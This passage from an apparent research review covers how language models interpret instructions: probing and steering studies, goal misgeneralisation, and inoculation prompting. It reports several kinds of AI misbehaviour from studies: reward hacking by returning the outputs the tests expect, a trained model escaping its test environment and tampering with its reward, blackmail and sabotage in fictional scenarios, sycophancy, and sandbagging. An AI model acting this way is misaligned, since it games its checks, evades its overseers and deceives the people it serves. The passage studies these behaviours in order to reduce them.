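Opposition thus appeared more often when the system and user instructions conflicted, but the model rarely resolved it in the system's favour. "Detected" is a generous term, though, because two instructions can push a single token in opposite directions without the model representing that they are incompatible. Zeng also found no such opposition in about three quarters of the system-user prompts.

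The next step was to try to strengthen the system's side by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Since the model readily obeyed majorities, Zeng subtracted the average activation on system-user prompts from the average on majority-minority prompts, and added the difference to new system-user prompts:

h′ = h + α(μ_majority − μ_system)

Here h is the original activation, the two μ terms are the averages, and α sets the strength. If the difference represented deference to the side with more standing, adding it should have made the model obey the system.

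In one test, the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times in an explanation of linear regression, while the user wanted it fewer than twice. With strong steering, the model used it 20 times, apparently obeying the system prompt. But when Zeng swapped the two demands, the model under the same steering used the word 339 times in a nonsensical loop, although the system prompt now required fewer than two uses. The steering pushed the model towards "like" whether the system prompt or the user asked for it, so Zeng concluded that it amplified instruction following in general.

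Zeng's probes suggest why the method failed. The directions that predicted which instruction the model would follow in system-user conflicts were almost unrelated to those for the social conflicts, so there was little reason to expect deference to carry over. Zeng also recorded the activations after the model had read both instructions, by which point the activations already combined information from both. Random directions of the same size sometimes changed the answers too, so it is doubtful that the chosen direction represented instruction following.

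Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested the same model again with stricter controls. If the model nearly always prefers one side in a given type of conflict, a probe can score well just by recognising the type. They therefore trained a classifier on only the type of conflict, the wording style and which side made which demand. It predicted the winner with 80% accuracy. A probe on the activations reached 97%, so the activations contained information beyond these surface facts.

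They also had more success with steering, after discarding broken text. They trained separate probes on four kinds of conflict, such as JSON (a data format) against plain text, and averaged the four directions. Adding the average raised obedience to the system from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%, so the most accurate probe was a poor guide to what would change the model's behaviour. But the average had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements they tried, and all four conflicts concerned format or style.

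Their check for broken text also casts doubt on Zeng's conclusion. In one of their settings, the model appeared to obey the system 27.6% of the time, but 98.3% of its output was repetition loops. Zeng's 339 uses of "like" may be the same kind of breakdown rather than excessive obedience.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run such a probe on the agent that opened pull request 287. If OpenAI ran one and it predicted, before the upload, that the agent would follow the GitHub instruction, that result would fit all four readings. To distinguish the readings, a probe would have to detect something more specific, such as whether the model represented the upload as forbidden. Researchers could train such a probe only on cases where they already knew how the model had interpreted its instructions.

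## The same training data, two different lessons

Developers choose what a model trains on and which outputs earn a reward, but it is still difficult to predict from the training how the model will interpret an instruction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching the coin and trained it on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent had become good at this, they moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

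Training rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but the coin was at the end of every training level, so pursuing either goal took the same moves and earned the same rewards. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment and a remedy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later went to coins wherever they were. Better-chosen training examples can therefore rule out a wrong lesson, just as a misplaced handwritten test separates two readings of "clean up the test folder", but only if someone thinks to include them.

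### Asking for the flaw

Researchers can keep a language model's training answers fixed and change only the instruction that comes before them. Two groups published this experiment in October 2025 and agreed to call the technique inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short maths problems and rewrote the correct solutions in Spanish, in all capitals. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, training the finished model further until it tended to answer this way. For some copies of the model, they put a one-line instruction before every problem during training and removed it afterwards. They then gave all the copies ordinary requests on other subjects.

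| Instruction during training | Solutions in the training data | Language of later answers | Later answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish, in capitals | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Spanish, in capitals | English | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish, in capitals | Spanish | Almost never |

The model learned whichever habit it had not been instructed to show. No one could have predicted from the problems and solutions alone which of the three models would result.

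Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, applied the idea to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They collected basic programming problems, each with one example test that a solution should pass.
2. They replaced every solution with a cheat that returned the output the test expected. If the problem was to add up a list and the test expected 6, the cheat would simply return 6.
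3. They added an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, and fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open-weight model, on the result. Other copies trained on the same cheats without the instruction.
4. They removed the instruction, set new problems, and checked the code against the visible test and two hidden ones.

The copies trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems. With two of the four instructions tried, the model solved more problems than it had before the training, even though every solution it trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Irrelevant instructions, such as avoiding C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

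The technique also reduced abusive replies, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and agreement with users' arithmetic mistakes. But small changes in wording mattered in the arithmetic experiment, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well and changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this spread, although the model still wrote insecure code. The same instruction helped when the training answers only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest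 that the model interprets such answers as signs of malice, and that the instruction explains the malice, so the model need not become malicious in general.

### Why an instruction changes the lesson

Their broader explanation is that training changes a model most when an example is surprising, meaning the model gave it a low probability. A model told to speak Spanish already expects a Spanish answer, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns to use them.

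Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula, which in words is

change in the flaw = k × (level that training rewards − level that the instruction already produces)

The left side is the change in the model's behaviour when nobody gives it the instruction. The factor k measures how much of the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose training rewards cheating on every problem, and the untrained model never cheats unless asked. If the instruction makes it cheat on 80% of problems, training can raise that by only 20 percentage points. With k equal to 1, the trained model would then cheat on 20% of problems given without the instruction, compared with 100% if it had been trained without the instruction.

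The formula implies that the instructions that best produce the flaw before training should also protect best against it. In four of five comparisons, the two effects correlated at 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat, yet they protected it, which the formula does not explain. Wichers and colleagues note that this model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Perhaps it learned to during fine-tuning.

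The method can also remove a trait the developer wanted. When the researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, asking for brevity during training left the model playful but much less brief afterwards. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

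The instruction is part of the training data, so these models did not really train on the same thing. But to explain what a model learned, a reader with a complete description of the training would still have to know how the model interpreted the instruction. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob." as the only instruction. This limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. The name had no such effect on a model that had not learned about Bob. A parallel test with "You are Alice." and capitals gave a weaker result, so the explanation is still incomplete.

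### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

A model trained this way may have learned to misbehave only in certain situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and then tried other system prompts. Harmless ones, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", brought back the wider misbehaviour. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

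Giving a good reason for the flaw had a similar result. In earlier work, users in the training data requested insecure code for legitimate purposes such as teaching, and the misbehaviour did not seem to spread. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misbehaviour on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like a teacher's request, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o trained on the same examples.

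Another of their experiments comes closest to showing models learn two different lessons from the same training data. They mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. During training, every example came with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten models on this data, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a training run.

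Nine of the ten models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it. The researchers then tried "When roleplaying, be funny!", which the models had not seen in training. Some models never answered "Hitler", while others gave that answer up to 90% of the time. Even a reader with the complete training data and instructions could not have predicted which models would do this.

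The forum post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that part of the technique's apparent success comes from models tying what they learn to the training prompt. In its experiments, varying the wording of the instruction during training weakened this tie, and both the wanted and unwanted traits then carried over more strongly to ordinary requests.

### Permission to cheat in realistic training

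Most of these experiments used fixed answers that someone else had written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Monte MacDiarmid led a study of reward hacking in this kind of training, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The setting was close to the company's production process, and models that learned to cheat on their tasks also misbehaved more widely. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study compared several ways of limiting this wider misbehavior.

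| What the researchers changed | Effect on the wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Told the model during training that hacking was acceptable | Fell by 75% to 90% |
| Gave the model ordinary safety training afterwards, using chat-like prompts | Disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent |
| Added the permission to finished attempts, then fine-tuned a model on them | Persisted, especially when the model acted as an agent |

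The models did not receive the permission during the tests, so obedience to it does not fully explain the large reduction. MacDiarmid's team thinks models learn from pre-training text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks this association. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so the cheating need not make it behave worse in other ways.

The last row of the table is harder to explain, since those attempts also included the permission. It may matter whether the model was responding to the permission when it wrote them. Dubiński and colleagues found a related difference when they trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When the training instruction was present, the model gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the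 training data also reduced misbehaviour in a different model, perhaps because the reasoning gave an innocent explanation for each false answer.

Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that giving permission also worked during reinforcement learning. Models that had cheated with permission scored almost the same on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. But neither result rules out misbehaviour that appears only with an untested prompt.

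### What Claude's constitution discloses

Outsiders rarely see the examples and rewards used to train a commercial model, but they may have a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, such as Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* or OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the January 2026 version of the constitution as an 84-page text, written primarily for Claude, that discusses the reasons behind the values Anthropic wants it to have. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

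Anthropic also uses the document in training. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic uses the document to generate example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

Readers can learn from the constitution what Anthropic was trying to teach Claude, so they can recognise some of its behaviour as a failure of the training. The constitution does not list the tasks Claude practised on or how each was scored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how much these details can matter. In February 2026, the company noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had picked up the habit from tasks that did mention one. Anthropic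 discarded three days of training to remove this and another unwanted habit. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or open to cheating.

Anthropic later trained a large model on 80 real sets of tasks that allowed cheating, to see what could happen without such checks. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes the experiment as a plausible stand-in for a training run without serious efforts to prevent cheating. Readers of the constitution could not tell how many such tasks remained in Claude's training, but auditors with access to a model's training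 data have searched that data successfully.

### Training on the reasons

Explanations might still narrow the range of lessons a model learns. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". William Clancey had a similar aim when he looked for the reason behind MYCIN's tetracycline rule, since someone who knows the reason can handle cases the rule's author did not foresee.

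*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers used fictional scenarios that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
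|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more discussion of ethics and values in the answers | About 3% |
| A much smaller set in which the assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most impressive because the training looked least like the test. The model learned to advise people in conversation, and then behaved better when it acted on its own. To produce this training set, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

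A model could learn a lesson as narrow as "do not blackmail anyone in a story like this" from plain examples of good behaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training drew on the newer methods. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

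Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that reasons can help a model apply the intended behaviour in new situations. The reasons may not account for the whole effect, since the answers that discussed ethics may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what made the stories effective, and they do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to hack if its tasks rewarded hacking.

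OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging experiment from March 2026. Researchers trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose either good or bad actions and the text gave their reasons. They then trained the copies to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects. The choice of documents affected answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. But in tests where the model acted as an agent, the two copies did not differ significantly on average from each other or from a copy trained on neither set. The result limits Anthropic's finding but doesn't contradict it, because these documents were about AIs in general and did not explain a specification, and the model received no safety training.

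*Shallow Beliefs* is a more direct challenge, because its researchers used documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express this view much more often, even in debates and when questioners argued against it, and it described its own hacks more favourably. Yet when the model learned to hack, its misbehaviour still spread to other tasks, whereas an instruction permitting the hacks had prevented that spread.

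## Praise or criticism: finding the sender's intent inside a model

People who show a chatbot a finished project often do not say whether they want praise or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether small open-weight models distinguish between the two. For all six models, a simple classifier could use the activations to identify what the sender wanted, but three of the models still often offered feedback to people who wanted only recognition.

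### Two messages with the same ending

Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. In one pair, both messages end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", so the sender presumably wants recognition. The other begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish", so the sender wants an evaluation.

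Kwon ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on all 120 messages and recorded its activations at the last position before the reply. Because both messages in a pair end with the same words, any difference between their activations at that point must come from the opening sentence.

The next step was to train a linear probe, the simplest kind, to predict from an activation what the sender wanted. Other researchers have trained probes to predict traits of the user, such as age, but this one concerned the purpose of a single message. It computes

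p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe calculates w·h by multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. p is the estimated probability that the sender wants recognition. For a three-number activation (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and b equal to −1, the sum in the brackets is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which Kwon first condensed to at most 40.

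Training adjusts w and b until the probe's predictions fit the labels, and leaves the model unchanged. The weights w also define a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more confidently the probe predicts recognition.

### Ruling out the words

With so many numbers available, a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the sender's intent. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes meant to detect malicious requests. The probes scored above 98% on requests similar to their training examples, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%. On a different collection of malicious requests, the accuracy of one probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% to 0.5%, which means it classified nearly all of them as harmless. When the researchers replaced the harmful content in requests with harmless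 content, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the probes still classified most of the new requests as malicious.

Kwon guarded against this by writing eight pairs of opening sentences. Kwon trained the probe on messages with seven of the pairs and tested it on messages with the eighth, repeating this until each pair had served as the test. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48 under the same conditions, about the same as guessing.

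Kwon also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels to measure the accuracy that chance alone could produce. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers* and describes a similar control, which detects probes that have only memorised their training examples.

| Layer of Qwen2.5-3B | Probe accuracy on new openings | Best accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
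| 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

In a version of the test where the wording revealed the answer, the probe scored 1.00 even at layer 6. With new openings, it did well only at later layers, which suggests that the model gradually computes something more general than the words. The probe was also perfect on objects it had not seen. It scored 0.99 on the base versions of two models, which had no post-training, so models can learn to represent this difference from pre-training alone.

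Only the evaluation messages contained a direct order, such as "be blunt", so the probe might have been detecting orders rather than intent. Kwon therefore wrote recognition messages that also made a request, such as asking the model to celebrate and leave out any notes. The probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on the four models tested, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

However, word counts are an easy baseline to beat because they can't capture that "be blunt" and "don't spare my feelings" mean much the same thing, whereas a language model can. The results show that the activation carries the meaning of the opening sentence, where the sender of each of these messages states fairly directly what they want.

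### When the sender leaves it unsaid

In a harder version, the sender said nothing about praise or criticism but mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going in their portfolio. The probe's accuracy on these messages was 0.87 to 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts.

A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both intents. A probe trained only on the warm messages classified the neutral ones with 0.83 accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama probe may therefore have relied heavily on features specific to warm messages.

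Kwon also had to decide what each sender wanted. Someone making a birdhouse for their mother might be glad to hear that the roof will leak. The probe's accuracy shows that the model distinguishes the two situations much as Kwon does, but not that real senders in those situations would want what Kwon decided they wanted.

Another test compared people who wanted sympathy for a problem with people who wanted a solution. Again, neither group said which they wanted. Probes scored 0.71 to 0.86, while word counts scored 0.57, so models can represent other kinds of unstated intent, though less clearly.

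### Unwanted feedback

When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave it without offering feedback in 65% of its replies. In the rest, it offered unrequested feedback or help, which Kwon identified automatically from the wording. Three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 replies without knowing how the model had produced them. By majority vote, they found that the model had met the wish for recognition 71% of the time.

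The table gives the same measure for all six models, with and without the steering described below. The probe scored 1.00 on every model.

| Model | Wish for recognition respected by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models had a clear gap between representing the intent and acting on it. Size alone doesn't explain which models had one, since Mistral-7B did better than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

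The sender's intent clearly influenced even those three models' replies, but much less reliably than the probe's perfect score might suggest. The two smaller Qwen models offered feedback to 77% and 80% of people who asked for it, and to 35% and 40% of people who wanted recognition.

A model that offers unwanted advice may therefore have understood the message but offered help anyway, because post-training could have made that a strong habit. Kwon found that an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised the rate on Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 93%. But a vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%, perhaps because the model interpreted it as encouragement to help.

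### Steering towards recognition

To find out whether the model uses what the probe detects, Kwon steered it, as Zeng had steered Llama, by adding a direction v at strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The difficult part is choosing v.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran a model on requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", then on the same requests with an added instruction to answer in a data format. They subtracted the first set of activations from the second and averaged the results to get a direction for that instruction. When they added such directions to prompts that did not mention any format, the share of replies in the right format rose from about 10% to about 30%.

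Kwon tried a similar subtraction between recognition and evaluation messages at layer 24, where the probe had done best. It failed, and strengthening it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon suspects that the average difference mixed the wish for recognition with the model's tendency to offer feedback to people who express that wish.

Kwon then used the probe's weights as the direction and searched for a layer where adding it worked. At layer 30, the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition rose from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. At higher strengths, the text began to break down. Kwon changed both the direction and the layer, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement. The improvement also appeared with objects that Kwon had not used to choose the direction, layer or strength.

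The 98% applies only to the start of a reply, since Kwon stopped each one after 40 tokens. In a related test, Qwen2.5-3B steered towards recognition offered feedback in 3 of 24 short replies, but in 17 of 24 when replies could run to 100 tokens. In the longer replies, it often acknowledged the achievement and then went back to giving advice. Steering had a more lasting effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might change its replies, so Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same size. Kwon scored each direction by how many more of 24 replies contained feedback when the model was steered towards evaluation than when it was steered towards recognition. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's direction scored 14 and the best random one scored 13. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 16 and 15. Most random directions scored far lower, so the probe's direction is unusual, but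 it beat the best random direction by only one reply on each model.

### What the steering changes

Steering towards recognition also reduced feedback to people who had asked for criticism. The share who received feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama-3.1-8B. The steering may have made the models treat the sender as wanting praise, or it may have suppressed feedback without changing how they interpreted the message.

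Kwon argues for the first explanation. The steered direction was nearly perpendicular to one that predicted whether a reply would contain feedback. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, was 0.09 to 0.13.

But directions that separate the same two outcomes can also be nearly perpendicular. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would obey the system prompt or the user, the resulting directions had average similarities of 0.02 to 0.30. The low similarity in Kwon's experiment therefore can't show that the steering changed something other than the tendency to give feedback. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether a successful steering direction recreates an activation the model would naturally use.

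One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to ask the steered model what the sender wants. If it answers "criticism" but then withholds criticism, the steering has probably changed its behaviour but not its interpretation.

### One direction for obedience, or many

If a model had a single internal signal for following instructions, operators could monitor that signal for any request. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for one in four small models. They paired five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks. They trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would comply.

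They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks they had not seen, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on types of instruction they had not seen. Training on 25 types of instruction instead of five did not help much.

As with the system-user conflicts, the probes may have detected only the type of instruction, which would not help with a new type. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more closely related to a prompt's phrasing than to the instruction's difficulty, though they checked this with only 20 prompts, all of which banned certain keywords.

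Steering along the direction raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered it. The direction therefore had some effect on behaviour, but far less than Kwon's.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, reached a similar conclusion about new types of instruction. They trained probes to detect whether a response followed its instruction on nine tasks, including writing an exact number of words, producing a positive review and using a formal style. Averaged over layers and positions, a general probe scored 0.63 to 0.72 across three models, while probes trained on a single task scored about 0.71 to 0.76. Single-task probes usually did poorly on other tasks unless those tasks required related skills. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many separate skills and have no general mechanism for checking whether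 a response follows its instruction.

They also found almost no signal before the response began. This seems to contradict Heo and colleagues, but it doesn't show that models fail to plan their own responses. Each model was reading responses taken from several models and from existing texts, and a model can't anticipate whether a response that something else wrote will be correct.

### Instruction vectors

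Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied where a model keeps an instruction after reading it. One of their prompts began "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly" and ended with the name of an animal. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them in three steps:

1. They ran the model on the full prompt and saved its activations at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop.
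2. They replaced the instruction with a single filler token, so that the model saw only the animal's name.
3. They inserted the saved activations at the filler token and checked whether the right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

The right answer did move up, so the activations at one punctuation mark carried enough of the instruction to guide the model. The researchers call these activations instruction vectors.

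A linear probe could tell from them which task the model had been given, with over 98% accuracy. But the probe gave no hint of how the layers worked together. For some pairs of layers, such as the third and seventh, inserting both activations at once helped more than the two separate improvements combined:

effect of layers i and j together > effect of layer i + effect of layer j

The researchers confirmed this for the ten most effective combinations in each task, so it may not be true of most pairs. Where it is true, anyone who changes one layer at a time will underestimate what that layer does.

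Kwon also found that at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfectly accurate but steering had almost no effect, while steering at layer 28 raised the rate to 100%. Kwon takes this to mean that the model represents the intent several layers before using it, but concedes that the same order might occur when a model acts on an intent normally. *Patches of Nonlinearity* suggests another possibility. The activation at layer 24 might matter only in combination with those at other layers, which steering at a single layer would miss.

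In the 1-billion-parameter models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention components passed information from the instruction to the answer. The pattern was nearly the same across instructions in the first few layers, then diverged. The researchers infer that an instruction vector selects which later parts of the network process the animal's name. Base models could also form these vectors, but needed post-training to use them this way. Together with Kwon's results on base models, this suggests that models learn to represent what people want during pre-training and to act on it during post-training.

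### Information the model doesn't use

Belinkov traces the risk that a probe picks up information the model doesn't use to the fact that the two learn separately.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists.

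The researchers then removed features from the activations and counted how many of the model's answers switched between "true" and "false". Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing a similar number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's direction therefore included some features that the model relied on, but most of the features it weighted heavily had little effect on the answer.

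In other cases, steering along the whole direction has no detectable effect. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, at eight points during training. Probes could read the relevant information almost perfectly at every size from the earliest point onwards. But steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training point, made answers worse in four and improved them in one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including using a probe's weights, consistently improved the model's answers. Those tests were small, but they suggest that Kwon's success with a probe's weights could not have been assumed.

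When steering fails, researchers can still compare a probe with the model's own answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests models on cause and effect, defines the gap as

gap = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the model's answers

for the same questions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly. A probe could recover the right answer 73.9% of the time, when guessing would have succeeded about 2% of the time. This is good evidence that the information was present, but a trained probe may combine pieces of information that the model never put together itself.

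### Applying the method to a coding agent

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading assistants of late 2026. Kwon also tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The probe scored 0.99, and the model respected the wish for recognition 78% of the time. Larger models may act on people's intentions more reliably, but these results are too few to establish a trend.

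A company could still use Kwon's design on its own coding agent. It could write pairs of conversations that end with the same request, "clean up the test folder", but differ in an earlier remark, which would imply either that the whole folder is disposable or that only the temporary files are. A probe trained on such pairs might reveal how the agent interprets an ambiguous request, and steering could help show whether that interpretation affects what it deletes.

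As with behavioural tests, the company would have to think of the possible interpretations first. If the agent took the request to mean tidying the folder and moving misplaced files, the probe would still classify its interpretation as either deleting everything or deleting only temporary files. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that probing starts from a researcher's hypotheses about what a model encodes, a restriction that activation readers try to avoid by describing activations in ordinary language.

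## A chat interface that shows what the model assumes about its user

How a chatbot interprets a request can depend on who it takes the user to be, and users rarely learn what it has assumed about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to show these assumptions to ordinary users. They were particularly concerned about sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they probably want to hear given their politics or background, and sandbagging, which here means giving worse answers to people who seem less educated.

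### Four traits beside the conversation

The prototype chat interface TalkTuner used probes on the activations of an open-weight Llama model to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the conversation displayed the estimates and updated them as the user wrote more. Users could also pin a trait to a value they chose. The interface then steered the model's activations towards that value, and users could see how the answer changed.

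The chatbot could answer the same travel question differently depending on the user's status setting. When someone asked how to get to Hawaii, it suggested a direct flight if the status was set to high and a connecting flight if it was set to low. In another case, the chatbot cut a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days after the status was lowered. Someone who saw only the shorter itinerary would have had no reason to suspect that an assumption about their income had affected it.

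Nineteen people tried the system. After six turns of conversation, the displayed traits were correct 78% of the time. Users generally welcomed the display, which helped them expose biased answers and made them feel more in control. But some were uncomfortable seeing a chatbot infer their traits, and some worried about privacy.

The study was small and used a model that is now far out of date. Users also couldn't tell what had caused a mistake in the panel. If it listed a woman as male, either the model had assumed she was male or the probe had measured the model's assumption incorrectly.

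### The user's traits and the model's assumptions

Three of TalkTuner's designers, Wattenberg, Viégas and Chen, later tested whether such representations affect a model's answers (*What Kind of User Are You*, 2025). They first measured how a user's traits changed what probes read from the activations, then altered the activations and measured the effect on the answer. They concluded that the representations influence answers, although their test conversations used ChatGPT and Llama in place of human users. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that models also infer gender, race and class from contextual cues, and that these inferences affect their behavior.

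*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the AI lab Transluce, distinguishes a user's real traits from what the model assumes about them, which it calls a "revealed belief". The researchers find this belief by asking the model questions whose answers depend on the trait. For example, if a model is asked where to renew a driving licence and names an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as a resident of Japan. The researchers sample several answers, have another model judge what each one assumes about the user, and average the results.

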